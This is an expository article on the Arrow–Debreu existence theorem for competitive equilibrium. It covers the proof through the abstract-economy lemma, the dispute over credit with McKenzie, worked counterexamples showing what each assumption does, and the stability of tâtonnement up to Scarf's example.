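Theorem II replaces IV.a with something closer to real life. Call a good desired if every consumer would always like more of it. Call a type of labour useful if firms can't produce it and if more of it would always let them make more of some desired good, without making less of anything else or using more of any other input. Theorem II keeps the remaining assumptions and adds these:

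- Each consumer could live within her endowment and still supply some useful labour.
- The economy could produce enough to leave a surplus of every good (Assumption V).
- At least one good is desired (VI), and at least one type of labour is useful (VII).

Arrow and Debreu give domestic service as their example of work that turns labour directly into something people want. They also state a variant in which owning some of a desired good can replace useful labour. Wald's theorem on pure exchange is a special case of that variant.

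### The abstract economy

The central lemma comes from a theorem Debreu published alone in 1952. It concerns what Arrow and Debreu later called an abstract economy, a game in which each agent's actions can restrict which actions the others can take. Let Aᵢ be the set of all actions agent i might take, let a₋ᵢ be the list of everyone else's actions, and let Fᵢ(a₋ᵢ) be the part of Aᵢ that those actions leave open to her. Her pay-off vᵢ(a) depends on the list a of all agents' actions. An equilibrium is a list in which every agent takes an open action and no other open action would give her a higher pay-off. If the sets Fᵢ(a₋ᵢ) don't depend on the others' actions, this is a Nash equilibrium.

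The lemma guarantees an equilibrium under three conditions:

- Each Aᵢ is non-empty, closed, bounded and convex.
- Each vᵢ is continuous, and the actions that give agent i at least any chosen pay-off form a convex set.
- Each Fᵢ(a₋ᵢ) is non-empty and convex, and Fᵢ has a closed graph and is continuous. Continuity here means that if the others' actions converge to a₋ᵢ, every action open at the limit is itself a limit of actions open along the way.

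Debreu's own theorem also covers some sets that are not convex, but Kakutani's theorem is enough for convex sets. The proof assigns to each list a the set of all lists in which every agent's action is a best reply to a among the actions open to that agent. This set is non-empty because a continuous pay-off reaches a maximum on a closed and bounded set, and it is convex by the second condition.

To see that the graph is closed, suppose aᵏ → a and agent i's best replies bᵏ to aᵏ converge to b. The action b is open at a, because Fᵢ has a closed graph. If another open action c were better than b, then by continuity there would be actions cᵏ, open at aᵏ, that converge to c. For large k these would give a higher payoff than bᵏ, which is impossible. So b is a best reply to a, and the graph is closed. By Kakutani's theorem, some list of actions therefore belongs to its own set of best replies, and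 that list is an equilibrium.

### The market participant

Arrow and Debreu turn their economy into a game with m + k + 1 agents.

| Agent | Chooses | From | To maximise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer i | a bundle xᵢ | the bundles in Xᵢ she can afford | uᵢ(xᵢ) |
| Firm j | a plan yⱼ | Yⱼ | p · yⱼ |
| Market participant | a price list p | the price simplex Δ | p · z |

The market participant chooses prices to maximize the value of the economy's excess demand, p · z. Raising the price of an over-demanded good increases this value, and so does lowering the price of a good in surplus. Arrow and Debreu point out the resemblance to the law of supply and demand, but they chose this pay-off because of what it implies at an equilibrium of the game.

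Suppose the game has an equilibrium. Since no consumer is ever fully satisfied, Walras's law gives p* · z* = 0. No other price list pays the market participant more than p*, so

p · z* ≤ p* · z* = 0 for every p in Δ.

This includes the list that puts a price of 1 on good h and 0 on everything else, which makes p · z* equal to the excess demand for good h. So no good has positive excess demand, and condition 4 holds. The other three conditions follow from what the agents choose and maximise.

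Away from equilibrium, firms may choose plans that lose money, and a shareholder might then be unable to afford any bundle in Xᵢ. Her set of options would be empty, but the lemma requires it to be nonempty. Arrow and Debreu therefore count her total dividends as zero whenever they would be negative. This makes no difference at equilibrium, where no firm makes a loss because it could shut down instead.

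### Bounding the choices

The lemma requires bounded sets of actions, but Yⱼ and Xᵢ may be unbounded. Suppose the bakery can make 40 loaves from one sack of flour and two hours of labour at any scale. At the prices above it earns $5 a sack, so it would always gain by expanding and has no best plan. But if the economy has only 100 sacks of flour and can't make more, the bakery can't bake more than 4,000 loaves.

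A plan or bundle is attainable if it can be combined with some choices by everyone else without causing excess demand for any good. Arrow and Debreu show that the attainable plans are bounded. If they were not, there would be a sequence of attainable lists of plans whose largest entry μ grows without limit. Dividing every plan by μ gives plans that are still possible, because firms can scale down by Assumption I.a. Endowments and minimum consumption, divided by μ, shrink to zero. The limit is a list of plans, at least one of them not zero, whose total has no negative entry.

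By I.b, that total must be zero. Each firm's plan is then the negative of the sum of the other firms' plans, so by I.c each plan is zero. This contradicts the choice of μ, which left at least one plan with an entry of size 1. Attainable production is therefore bounded, and so is attainable consumption, since people can consume only what they own and what firms make.

Arrow and Debreu now enclose all attainable plans and bundles in the interior of a large cube and let consumers and firms choose only within it. In the example, a cube that allows 5,000 loaves would be big enough for the bakery. The sets of actions are then closed, bounded and convex.

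### Continuity of the budget

The lemma's only unchecked condition is that a consumer's options change continuously with prices and profits. Suppose prices pᵏ converge to p, her income rᵏ converges to r, and she can afford the bundle x at prices p with income r. We need bundles xᵏ that converge to x, where she can afford each xᵏ at prices pᵏ with income rᵏ.

If x costs less than r, she can still afford it once pᵏ is close to p. If x costs exactly r, it may be slightly too expensive at every pᵏ. Let x′ be a bundle that costs less than r at p, and mix the two, taking λᵏx + (1 − λᵏ)x′ with the largest λᵏ ≤ 1 that she can afford. When x is too expensive, this is

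λᵏ = (rᵏ − pᵏ · x′) / (pᵏ · x − pᵏ · x′).

The numerator and the denominator both converge to r − p · x′, which is positive, so λᵏ → 1 and the mixture converges to x.

For instance, a consumer who owns two apples and two loaves has an income of 2 when both prices are ½, and can just afford four apples. If the price of apples is 0.6 and that of bread 0.4, her income is still 2, but four apples cost 2.4. She can still afford a mixture of ⅚ of the four-apple bundle and ⅙ of the empty bundle, which is about 3.33 apples. At prices of 0.51 and 0.49 she can afford about 3.92 apples, and the number approaches four as the prices approach ½.

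The argument fails if there is no cheaper bundle x′. Assumption IV.a guarantees one at all prices. It provides a bundle smaller than the consumer's endowment in every entry, which costs less than the endowment because at least one price is positive. Geanakoplos explains in *Kenneth Arrow's Contributions to General Equilibrium* that without some such assumption, demand can jump when a consumer's income and the price of a good reach zero at the same time.

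### Removing the bounds

The lemma gives an equilibrium of the game inside the cube. To show that it is also an equilibrium without the cube, Arrow and Debreu first add up the budgets, which gives p* · z* ≤ 0. The market participant's choice then implies z* ≤ 0 by the argument above. So every plan and bundle in this equilibrium is attainable and therefore lies in the interior of the cube.

Suppose a consumer could afford a better bundle x′ outside the cube. Then she could also afford any mixture of x′ and her chosen bundle xᵢ*, and by III.c each mixture containing some of x′ would be better than xᵢ*. A mixture with only a little of x′ would lie inside the cube, where she has already chosen the best bundle she can afford. So there is no such x′. The same reasoning shows that no firm has a more profitable plan outside the cube. The equilibrium is therefore still an equilibrium when the cube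 is removed, which proves Theorem I.

### The proof of Theorem II

Under the weaker assumption, a consumer may have only her labour to sell, and if her wage is zero, the cheaper bundle x′ may not exist. Arrow and Debreu begin by forbidding the market participant to set the wage of any useful labour below a small floor ε. Everyone can then earn something, and the previous argument, with a larger cube, gives an equilibrium for each small ε. If every useful wage is above the floor in one of these equilibria, the floor makes no difference, and the original economy has an equilibrium too.

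Otherwise, the wage for some useful type of labour is at the floor however small ε is. As ε shrinks to zero, some sequence of these equilibria converges to a limit in which that wage is zero. Firms could then use more of this labour at no cost and make more of some desired good. If that good had a positive price, this would increase their profits, but in the limit they already earn the most they can, so the good's price must be zero.

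In the limit, no bundle that a consumer prefers to her own costs less than her own. But if Xᵢ contained a cheaper bundle, she could move a little towards it and more than make up for the loss with the free good, ending up better off for less money. So every consumer must have the cheapest bundle she could live on. Assumption V says that firms could produce enough to leave a surplus of every good over some possible total consumption. That output would be worth more than what firms produce in the limit, which only covers the cost of the cheapest consumption, so firms aren't maximising profit. This contradiction proves that the floor must stop mattering for some ε.

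### The shorter proof by excess demand

In the game, the fixed point is a list of everybody's choices. The proof is shorter if one first adds up the choices of all consumers and firms and then looks for a fixed point in prices and total excess demand alone. David Gale published this shorter proof in 1955, and Hukukane Nikaido and Debreu each published a version in 1956. *Arrow and Debreu De-Homogenized* (Düppe 2012), a history based on Debreu's papers, dates Debreu's discovery of it to the late spring or early summer of 1954. Debreu had hoped to do without a fixed-point theorem and asked several leading mathematicians whether he could, but he never found such a proof.

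For each price list p in Δ, let Z(p) be the set of excess demands that can result when everyone makes a best choice at those prices. Suppose that these sets are non-empty and convex, that they all lie in one closed, bounded and convex set B, that Z has a closed graph, and that p · z ≤ 0 for every z in Z(p). Then there is a price list p* in Δ and an excess demand z* in Z(p*) with z* ≤ 0.

To prove this, let M(z) be the set of price lists that make z most expensive, and consider the correspondence from Δ × B to itself that sends (p, z) to all pairs (p′, z′) with p′ in M(z) and z′ in Z(p). It satisfies Kakutani's conditions, so it has a fixed point (p*, z*). Since p* makes z* as expensive as possible,

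p · z* ≤ p* · z* ≤ 0 for every p in Δ,

and trying the corners of the simplex shows that z* ≤ 0. The market participant is still there, in the form of M, but all the other agents have merged into Z.

This version needs a small change for the economy of apples and bread, because demand for apples grows without limit as their price approaches zero. Debreu handled such cases in his 1975 survey by defining the market participant's reply separately on the edges of the simplex. If some goods are free, the reply consists of all price lists that give only those goods a positive price. The graph stays closed because, when some prices approach zero, excess demand for at least one of the goods becoming free grows without limit, so the market participant puts all the weight on goods that are becoming free. No edge point can be a fixed point, because the reply there gives a positive price only to goods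 whose current price is zero. At a fixed point in the interior, excess demand is zero or negative for every good by the usual argument, and since all prices are positive, Walras's law makes it exactly zero.

If prices lie on the simplex, with apples at q and bread at 1 − q, excess demand in the example is (1 − q)/(2q) − ⅓ for apples, as before, and q/(3(1 − q)) − ½ for bread.

| Price of apples, q | Excess demand, apples | Excess demand, bread | Market participant's reply |
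|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no limit | −½ | q = 1 |
| ½ | +1/6 | −1/6 | q = 1 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0 | any q from 0 to 1 |
| ⅔ | −1/12 | +1/6 | q = 0 |
| 1 | −⅓ | no limit | q = 0 |

When q is below 0.6, apples are in shortage, so the prices that maximize the value of excess demand put all the weight on apples, and the reply is 1. When q is above 0.6, bread is in shortage, and the reply is 0. At 0.6 excess demand is zero, so its value is zero at any prices and every reply is equally good. The graph of the reply is a horizontal line at 1 up to 0.6, a vertical line at 0.6, and a horizontal line at 0 after that. It crosses the diagonal only at 0.6, the equilibrium price.

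Repeating the reply does not lead to this price. From q = ½, the market participant replies with 1, then replies to 1 with 0 and to 0 with 1, so the price alternates between 1 and 0 for ever.

### Two drafts and a shared mistake

Arrow and Debreu came to the existence problem separately. They had already duplicated each other's work in August 1950, when each presented a proof, using convex sets, that competitive equilibria are Pareto optimal. That result led Arrow to the question of existence. Nash's paper gave him the idea of treating the economy as a game, and in November 1951 he completed a technical report with an existence proof. Debreu, who had trained in Paris as a pure mathematician, was working on the problem at the Cowles Commission, an economics research institute in Chicago.

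At the end of January 1952 Tjalling Koopmans, a senior economist at Cowles, gave Debreu a copy of Arrow's report. Düppe traces the exchange that followed through their letters. On 5 February Debreu sent Arrow, who was travelling in Europe, an outline of his own approach and a list of comments, one of which pointed out an error in Arrow's treatment of zero prices. Arrow conceded the point on 8 March and identified a very similar mistake in a paper Debreu had sent him, which needed to assume strictly positive endowments. Both drafts failed when a consumer had nothing of value to sell, a problem that Assumption IV.a in the published theorem fixes.

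In the same letter Arrow proposed a joint paper, and Debreu agreed within a week. Debreu preferred a more general fixed-point theorem, while Arrow argued that economists were only beginning to get used to convex sets and Kakutani's theorem. Debreu put the general theorem in a separate article in 1952, and the joint paper kept to convex sets. Arrow worried more about what the assumptions meant. When the economist William Vickrey objected that a person's endowment might not be enough to live on, Arrow wrote to Debreu that equilibrium through the death of some consumers "seems a gruesome solution".

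Historians disagree about who thought of the agent who sets prices. Düppe credits Arrow, and reports that Debreu found the device artificial. Geanakoplos credits Debreu, and says that Arrow's draft used a different device, in which each consumer had an opponent who aimed to punish her for overspending. In the letter that Düppe quotes, Debreu objects to "fictitious players", in the plural, and to Arrow's use of a theorem by Harold Kuhn and Albert Tucker, which replaces a constraint with a penalty for breaking it. These objections fit Geanakoplos's description rather well, but Arrow's draft could have contained both devices, so we can't tell from the letter who had the price-setter first. In a footnote to their joint paper, however, Arrow and Debreu trace a similar idea to an article that Debreu published in 1951.

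Arrow and Debreu first met on 10 December 1952 at Stanford. On 27 December Debreu presented their paper to the Econometric Society in Chicago. They finished the text in May 1953, and it appeared in the July 1954 issue of the society's journal, *Econometrica*.

### McKenzie's proof and the question of credit

McKenzie (1954) had published another existence proof, *On Equilibrium in Graham's Model of World Trade and Other Competitive Systems*, in the journal's previous issue, in April 1954. He used Kakutani's theorem to show that Frank Graham's model of international trade has exactly one equilibrium. Graham's assumptions were restrictive, but McKenzie stated that his method also worked when they were considerably relaxed. He assumed constant returns to scale, under which firms earn no profit in equilibrium, so he did not need to say who receives profits. Arrow and Debreu had to assign every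 firm's profit to its owners because they allowed decreasing returns.

McKenzie had presented his work at the same Chicago meeting. According to Düppe, McKenzie spoke the day after Debreu, who attended the talk and remarked from the floor that his own paper with Arrow implied McKenzie's result. Debreu did not tell Arrow about McKenzie's proof. He later refereed McKenzie's article, although it competed with his paper with Arrow, which was published without any reference to McKenzie.

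Some of the accusations against Debreu go beyond the evidence. The economist Barkley Rosser, in *The Continuing Effort To Properly Credit Lionel McKenzie Regarding General Equilibrium Theory* (2014), writes that McKenzie spoke a day before Debreu and that Debreu, as a referee, delayed McKenzie's article. Düppe, working from Debreu's own record of events, writes that Debreu spoke first and attributes the slow refereeing to the first two referees, Nash and Leonid Hurwicz. Rosser would like McKenzie's name to come first in the name of the theory. He judges McKenzie's proof much simpler but the Arrow–Debreu result slightly more general.

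Weintraub (2011), in *Retrospectives*, found that prominent publications of the 1950s credited McKenzie with a simultaneous discovery, and that economists gradually forgot his part. Arrow won the Nobel Prize in 1972 and Debreu in 1983, but McKenzie never won one. Düppe found no case of either man acknowledging McKenzie's equivalent proof until after Arrow's prize. In his 1975 survey, Debreu put McKenzie's paper first among the forerunners of the existence theorem he presented.

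Düppe and Weintraub told the story at length in a 2014 book. In a review, Olav Bjerkholt called the book "sloppy" on a number of details. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Finding Till Düppe* reports this criticism and partly disputes it. Another review article, *On the Finding of an Equilibrium*, rejects the book's larger claim that the 1954 proofs came to symbolise a new intellectual culture in American economics. The dates of the two issues of *Econometrica* establish the order of publication independently of the book.

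## What each assumption does, and how far it can be weakened

Each assumption of the 1954 theorem supports a particular step of the proof, and small examples show how an economy can lack an equilibrium when one of them fails. Economists have since weakened most of the assumptions and dropped several.

### Owning some of every good

In the proof, budgets change continuously with prices because each consumer could live on less than she has of every good (Assumption IV.a). Without this assumption, an equilibrium may not exist. Suppose A owns one unit of x and one of y and wants only y, while B owns one unit of x and no y and wants only x. The price of y must be positive, because A would want an unlimited amount of y if it were free. We can therefore set the price of y to 1 and call the price of x p. If p is positive, A can spend 1 + p on y, so she demands more than the one unit that exists.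 If p is zero, B wants an unlimited amount of x. So no prices give an equilibrium.

The problem is that B's demand for x jumps from one unit to infinity when p reaches zero. At any positive p, his income of p buys exactly one unit. At p = 0 he has no income, but x is free, so his demand is unlimited.

If B also starts with a small amount ε of y, A still demands 1 + p units of y, but the total supply is now 1 + ε, so the market for y clears at p = ε. B's income is then p + ε = 2ε, which is exactly enough to buy both units of x. An equilibrium therefore exists for any positive ε, however small, but not for ε = 0.

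Hammond (1991), in *Irreducibility, Resource Relatedness and Survival in Equilibrium with Individual Non-convexities*, calls the assumption absurd. He points out that once a theory treats goods at different dates and places as different goods, the assumption requires everyone to be "both omnipresent and immortal". Arrow told Hammond that he and Debreu delayed their joint paper while they worked out the weaker conditions of Theorem II. Those conditions still don't cover Wald's example of an exchange economy with no equilibrium. Arrow and Debreu note that each of the three consumers in that economy owns a single good, and two of them have none of the only good that all three always want.

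Theorem II assumes that there is a good every consumer always wants more of. McKenzie found this implausible, and in 1959 he replaced it with a condition called irreducibility. The condition must hold for every feasible allocation and every way of dividing the consumers into two groups. It requires the second group's endowments to include goods that, when added to what the first group already has, could make someone in the first group better off and nobody in it worse off. The example above fails this condition when A is the first group and B the second, because B owns only x, which is no use to A.

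To see how irreducibility helps, take the simple case in which everyone could survive without consuming anything. The first step of the proof is to find prices at which markets clear and nobody could reach her level of utility for less. Hammond calls this a compensated equilibrium, and it can exist without Assumption IV.a. In the example, x is free, y costs 1, and B has both units of x. He would like more x, but the bundle he has costs nothing, so he couldn't reach the same utility for less.

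In a compensated equilibrium, anyone with a positive income has the best bundle she can afford, by the mixing argument that Arrow and Debreu used for budgets. At least one person has a positive income, since some good has a positive price and somebody owns it. Suppose some people have no income. By irreducibility, goods they own could make someone with a positive income better off and nobody else with a positive income worse off. Her new bundle would cost more than her income, and the new bundles of the others with positive incomes would cost at least as much as their incomes, so the added goods must be worth something. But the owners of those goods have no income, a contradiction. So everyone has a positive income, and the compensated equilibrium is a competitive one.

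Hammond shows that the condition behind Theorem II is a special case of irreducibility. He also proves that a slightly more general version of irreducibility is the weakest condition that guarantees every consumer a cheaper option in every compensated equilibrium.

When people need a minimum to live on, a positive income may not be enough to guarantee an equilibrium. In another of Hammond's examples, one consumer owns six bolts and another owns four nuts, and both want nuts and bolts in pairs. The bolt owner must consume at least six items. At equal prices she would exchange three bolts for three nuts, and the other consumer wants two of each, so together they demand five nuts when there are only four. If nuts are cheaper than bolts, they demand even more nuts. If nuts are slightly more expensive, the only six items she can afford are her own bolts, and there is a shortage of bolts because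 the other consumer wants some too.

The 1954 theorems also require that everyone be able to survive without trade. This excludes an economy in which one person owns only grain, another owns only water, and both need some of each to live, even though trade could support them both. *The Classical Theorem on Existence of Competitive Equilibrium* (McKenzie, 1981) removed this requirement. *On the Existence of Competitive Equilibrium in Classical Finite Economies* (Kubota, 2004) obtains the same result from resource relatedness, a condition that Arrow and Frank Hahn introduced in 1971. One person is resource related to another if the other's resources could make her better off without making anyone worse off. The condition requires such links between all consumers, either directly or through a chain.

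### Convex preferences

Assumption III.c states that going part of the way towards a better bundle is already an improvement. The proof needs it because Kakutani's theorem requires each consumer's best bundles to form a convex set. Suppose a single consumer owns one unit each of x and y and has utility x² + y². At equal prices, keeping her endowment gives utility 2, while exchanging it for two units of one good gives 4. She therefore demands two units of a good of which only one exists. If one good is cheaper, she buys more than two units of it. No prices make her keep what she has, so there is no equilibrium.

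With two such consumers there is one. At equal prices, one of them takes both units of x and the other takes both units of y. Whether the market clears depends on whether the number of consumers is odd or even, but the mismatch never exceeds one unit:

| Consumers | Supply of x | Possible demand for x at equal prices | Smallest mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 or 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0, 2 or 4 | 0 |
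| 3 | 3 | 0, 2, 4 or 6 | 1 |
| 1,001 | 1,001 | any even number up to 2,002 | 1 |

A theorem of Lloyd Shapley and Jon Folkman, which Ross Starr published in 1969, extends this to any number of goods. Starr's dictionary entry *Shapley–Folkman theorem* gives the exact statement. Let S₁, …, Sₘ be closed and bounded sets in N-dimensional space, and let W be the set of all totals that can be formed by taking one point from each. Then any weighted average x of points in W can be written as x₁ + … + xₘ, where each xᵢ is a weighted average of points in Sᵢ and at most N of the xᵢ lie outside their own Sᵢ. If each Sᵢ fits inside a ball of radius L, some point of W lies within L√N of x.

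In a market, Sᵢ is the set of consumer i's best bundles and N is the number of goods. Starr filled the gaps in everyone's preferences, so that the usual existence theorem gives an equilibrium, and then went back to the actual preferences at the same prices. Suppose there are 1,001 consumers. 500 take two units of x, 500 take two units of y, and one is left with a unit of each, which is the average of her two best bundles but not one of them. If she takes two units of x instead, x is one unit short and y has one unit left over. Total demand is then √2 away from supply, within the theorem's bound of 2. The bound does not grow with the number of consumers, so the mismatch per person shrinks towards zero as the market gets larger.

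Aumann (1964), in *Existence of Competitive Equilibria in Markets with a Continuum of Traders*, obtained an exact equilibrium by assuming as many traders as there are points on a line, each too small to affect the total. Half of them can take x and half y, with nobody left over. More generally, by Lyapunov's theorem, the possible totals in such a market form a convex set even if no individual's set of best bundles is convex. Schmeidler (1969), in *Competitive Equilibria in Markets with a Continuum of Traders and Incomplete Preferences*, simplified Aumann's proof and extended it to traders who can't compare every pair of bundles.

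Rustichini and Yannelis argue in *What is Perfect Competition?* that Aumann's continuum of traders is too small when there are infinitely many goods, and that perfect competition requires "many more" traders than goods. This fits the Shapley–Folkman bound, which grows with the number of goods.

Sometimes equilibrium fails to exist because of what people can consume, not what they prefer. In *(Non)-Existence of Walrasian Equilibrium*, Border (2017) imagines two people who each own a unit of football in Los Angeles and another in St. Louis, but can watch in only one city. Both value a unit in Los Angeles twice as much as one in St. Louis. Unless it also costs twice as much, they both choose the same city and demand more than exists. If it does cost twice as much, each can afford 1½ units in Los Angeles or 3 in St. Louis and is indifferent between them. The market still can't clear, because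 no combination of these choices adds up to the two units available in each city. With a third such person there would be three units in each city, and the market could clear if two people bought the units in Los Angeles and one bought those in St. Louis.

Even a continuum of traders may not guarantee an equilibrium when goods are indivisible. If everyone has the same income, a small rise in the price of a house can put it out of everyone's reach, and total demand drops abruptly. Hammond (2004), in *Competitive Market Mechanisms as Social Choice Procedures*, notes that existence theorems for such cases typically add a "dispersion" assumption. If incomes are spread out, for example, only a few people are at the threshold at any one price.

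### Production without limits

Firms' best plans must also form a convex set, and Assumption I.a ensures this by ruling out increasing returns to scale. Suppose L hours of labour make L² loaves, and the only consumer has 10 hours of labour to sell and wants only bread. With a wage of w and a bread price of p, the firm's profit is pL² − wL. If p is positive, profit grows without limit as the firm expands, whatever the wage, so the firm has no best plan. If bread is free, the consumer wants an unlimited amount. So there is no equilibrium, although the economy could make 100 loaves.

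The Shapley–Folkman theorem covers a milder case, in which a firm's average cost falls up to some level of output and then rises. Suppose a bakery's average cost is lowest at 100 loaves a day, and a town wants 1,050 loaves a day at a price equal to that cost. Ten bakeries would make 50 loaves too few and eleven would make 50 too many, but either mismatch is smaller than one bakery's output.

If average cost keeps falling however large the firm grows, one firm can serve the whole market most cheaply, and adding consumers does not change this. Some later theories therefore replace profit maximisation with the rule that the firm sets its price equal to marginal cost, the cost of one more loaf. In the example, when the firm uses all 10 hours, another hour would yield about 20 loaves, so the price is 1/20. The firm sells 100 loaves for 5 and pays 10 in wages. Both markets clear only if a tax covers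 this loss of 5. The consumer pays the tax out of her wages and has 5 left, exactly enough to buy the bread.

The assumptions that keep choices bounded are harder to give up. A firm that could make bread from nothing would have no best plan at any positive price of bread. The lower limit on each person's consumption also keeps choices bounded, but it doesn't hold when traders can sell unlimited amounts of securities they don't own, which a later section discusses.

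### Satiation and unwanted goods

Walras's law depends on Assumption III.b, that no consumer is ever fully satisfied. Suppose bread is the only good and two people own a loaf each. One is full after half a loaf, while the other always wants more. At a positive price, the second person can afford only one loaf, so half a loaf goes unsold. At a price of zero, she wants an unlimited amount, so no price clears the market.

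Arrow and Debreu point out that a consumer may have a point of satiation as long as the economy could never supply enough for her to reach it. If the first person were full only after three loaves, the two that exist could not satiate her, and there would be no problem. Atsushi Kajii showed in 1996 how paper money can deal with the remaining cases. If each person is given a banknote worth half a loaf, the hungry one spends hers on the spare half-loaf, and the other, who has nothing she wants to buy, doesn't mind keeping the money.

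Arrow and Debreu's definition of equilibrium also lets a surplus disappear at no cost. This is unrealistic for sewage or nuclear waste, which people pay others to take away. These goods in effect have negative prices, which the price simplex excludes. In 1975 Oliver Hart and Harold Kuhn proved that an equilibrium exists without assuming free disposal, and Theodore Bergstrom gave another proof in 1976.

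One short argument lets prices range over a solid ball, the set of all p with |p| ≤ 1, which is convex and includes negative prices. It gives consumers extra income totalling 1 − |p|. Consumers spend all their income, so the value of excess demand, p · z, equals 1 − |p|. As before, the market participant chooses the p that maximises p · z. If z were not zero, this p would have length 1 and point in the direction of z, so p · z would be positive. But p · z equals 1 − |p|, which is zero when p has length 1, a contradiction. So z = 0, and every market clears exactly. Then 1 − |p| = p · z = 0, so the extra income disappears and prices are not all zero.

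### Incomplete and circular preferences

A consumer with a utility function can compare any two bundles, and her preferences never form a cycle. Real people may be unable to compare two bundles, or may prefer a to b, b to c and c to a. Andreu Mas-Colell proved in 1974 that an equilibrium can exist without either assumption, and in 1975 Wayne Shafer and Hugo Sonnenschein extended the lemma on abstract economies to such preferences.

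Let P(x) be the set of bundles that a consumer strictly prefers to x. Shafer and Sonnenschein assume that small enough changes in two bundles never undo a strict preference between them, and that x is never a weighted average of bundles in P(x). They look for an affordable bundle x such that the consumer can afford nothing in P(x).

To find one, they define a number g(x, y) for every pair of bundles. It is zero if she doesn't prefer y to x. Otherwise it is the distance from (x, y) to the nearest pair in which she doesn't prefer the second bundle to the first. Because g is continuous, it can take the place of utility. For each x, they take the affordable bundles y with the highest g(x, y), together with all their weighted averages. Kakutani's theorem gives a fixed point, a bundle x that is a weighted average of the bundles that maximize g(x, y). If she could afford anything she preferred to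 x, the highest g(x, y) would be positive, so she would prefer all of these bundles to x. But then x would be a weighted average of bundles in P(x), which the second assumption rules out.

Averaging makes circular preferences manageable. In rock, paper, scissors, each move loses to another, but no strategy beats an equal mixture of all three on average. Similarly, a consumer who prefers bundle A to B, B to C and C to A may be content with a mixture of the three.

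McKenzie's 1981 proof also does not require transitive preferences. A 2022 theorem by Konrad Podczeck and Nicholas Yannelis also does not require free disposal, and it allows preferences to be discontinuous and to depend on prices and other people's choices.

### Whether the assumptions are too unrealistic

Some economists object that the theorem rests on too many unrealistic assumptions to be informative about actual economies. Arrow and Debreu conceded that Assumption IV.a is unrealistic, but they expected the conditions of Theorem II to hold "in a wide variety of actual situations". Their main defence was that a model of real markets must at least be consistent. This is correct, but it is a limited defence because a consistent model can still be false.

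The objection must also allow for the assumptions being sufficient but not necessary. Two consumers with the utility function x² + y² violate Assumption III.c and still have an equilibrium. An unrealistic assumption matters only if the conclusion depends on it, and the later theorems prove existence without complete preferences, transitive preferences or free disposal. The objection is stronger against the assumptions those theorems keep, above all the assumption that everyone takes prices as given.

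*Markets with Many More Agents than Commodities* calls the price-taking assumption "nonsensical" when the number of agents is finite, because each agent should then have some influence on prices. For the same reason, Aumann (1964), in *Markets with a Continuum of Traders*, proposed the continuum as the most natural model of perfect competition. His model makes price-taking coherent, but it doesn't show that price-taking holds in actual economies, which have finitely many traders.

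Ellerman (2020) argues that the Arrow–Debreu model fails even as an idealisation, because it misdescribes an economy in which people can buy or rent all the factors of production. He contrasts it with McKenzie's model, which assumes constant returns. With decreasing returns, a firm can earn a profit in equilibrium, but if anyone can hire the same inputs, it is hard to see why others don't copy the firm until the profit is gone. Arrow and Debreu keep their model consistent by appealing to inputs that a firm can't sell, but the model then doesn't describe Ellerman's economy, where every input has a market.

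The conditions can be informative even where they fail. Suppose that weaving a roll of cloth takes one worker and one loom, and there are 15 workers and 10 looms. The workers own nothing but their labour, and all will work at any positive wage but not for nothing. At any positive wage at least five workers are unemployed, so the wage should fall, but at a wage of zero nobody works, so there is no equilibrium. In Cassel's system the wage could fall to zero because workers supplied the same labour at any wage. The economy here is also not irreducible, because once all the looms are in use, the loom owners gain nothing from more labour. Arrow and Debreu discuss this kind of failure and identify it with structural unemployment.

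## What existence leaves open: uniqueness, stability and computation, 1958–2026

Arrow and Debreu left open how many equilibria an economy has, whether a market would move towards one, and how to calculate one. Economists took up these problems in the following two decades, and computer scientists are still working on the last.

### When tâtonnement converges

Walras adjusted one market at a time. In 1941 Paul Samuelson replaced these rounds with a rule that moves all prices at once, each at a speed equal to the excess demand for its good:

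dpⱼ/dt = zⱼ(p) for every good j.

As in Walras's version, nobody trades until prices stop moving. In 1958 Arrow and Leonid Hurwicz began a systematic search for conditions under which prices stop, and a year later, with H. D. Block, they proved the best-known result, which concerns gross substitutes. Goods are gross substitutes if a rise in the price of one, with the other prices unchanged, raises excess demand for each of the others. Butter and margarine fit this definition, but cars and petrol don't.

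If all goods are gross substitutes, an economy can have only one list of equilibrium prices, apart from scale. Suppose there were two, p and q, with q scaled so that none of its prices is lower than in p and the price of at least one good, k, is the same in both. If the other prices rise from p to q one at a time, each rise increases excess demand for k, so excess demand for k must be higher at q than at p. But it is zero at both, a contradiction.

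To prove convergence, Arrow, Block and Hurwicz showed that the excess demand at any wrong prices p has a positive value at the equilibrium prices p*, so p* · z(p) > 0. In the economy of apples and bread, p* is 1.5 for apples and 1 for bread. At an apple price of 1, excess demand is +1/6 for apples and −1/6 for bread, which is worth 1/12 at p*. The squared distance between p and p* changes at the rate

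2(p − p*) · z(p) = −2p* · z(p) < 0,

because p · z(p) = 0 by Walras's law. Prices therefore keep getting closer to equilibrium, wherever they start.

### Scarf's example

In 1960 the economist Herbert Scarf published an economy in which they don't. It has three goods and three consumers, each of whom owns one unit of one good. Consumer 1 owns good 1 and wants goods 1 and 2 in equal amounts. Consumer 2 owns good 2 and wants equal amounts of 2 and 3, and consumer 3 owns good 3 and wants equal amounts of 3 and 1. Consumer 1 has an income of p₁, which buys p₁/(p₁ + p₂) units of each good she wants. Adding up the demands and subtracting the supplies gives

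- z₁ = p₃/(p₁ + p₃) − p₂/(p₁ + p₂)
- z₂ = p₁/(p₁ + p₂) − p₃/(p₂ + p₃)
- z₃ = p₂/(p₂ + p₃) − p₁/(p₁ + p₃).

All three excess demands are zero only when the prices are equal. Under Samuelson's rule, p₁² + p₂² + p₃² stays constant, by Walras's law. The product p₁p₂p₃ also stays constant, because its rate of change is p₂p₃z₁ + p₁p₃z₂ + p₁p₂z₃, and the terms cancel when we substitute the equations for z₁, z₂ and z₃. For a given sum of squares, the product is largest when the prices are equal. Prices that start unequal have a smaller product, and since it never changes, they never become equal.

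Suppose the prices start at (2, 1, 1). Good 1 is too expensive, but its market clears, so its price does not move at first. There is a shortage of good 2 and an equal surplus of good 3, so p₂ rises and p₃ falls. The prices later pass through (1, 2, 1) and (1, 1, 2), return to (2, 1, 1), and repeat this cycle for ever. These goods aren't gross substitutes, because when good 2 gets more expensive, consumer 1 buys less of good 1 as well.

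In 2004, Christopher Anderson, Charles Plott and colleagues tested whether prices would still circle without Samuelson's rule. They gave participants in laboratory markets Scarf's preferences and let them trade at any price they could agree on. Average prices circled the equilibrium, in the direction that the equations predict.

### One equilibrium, three or infinitely many

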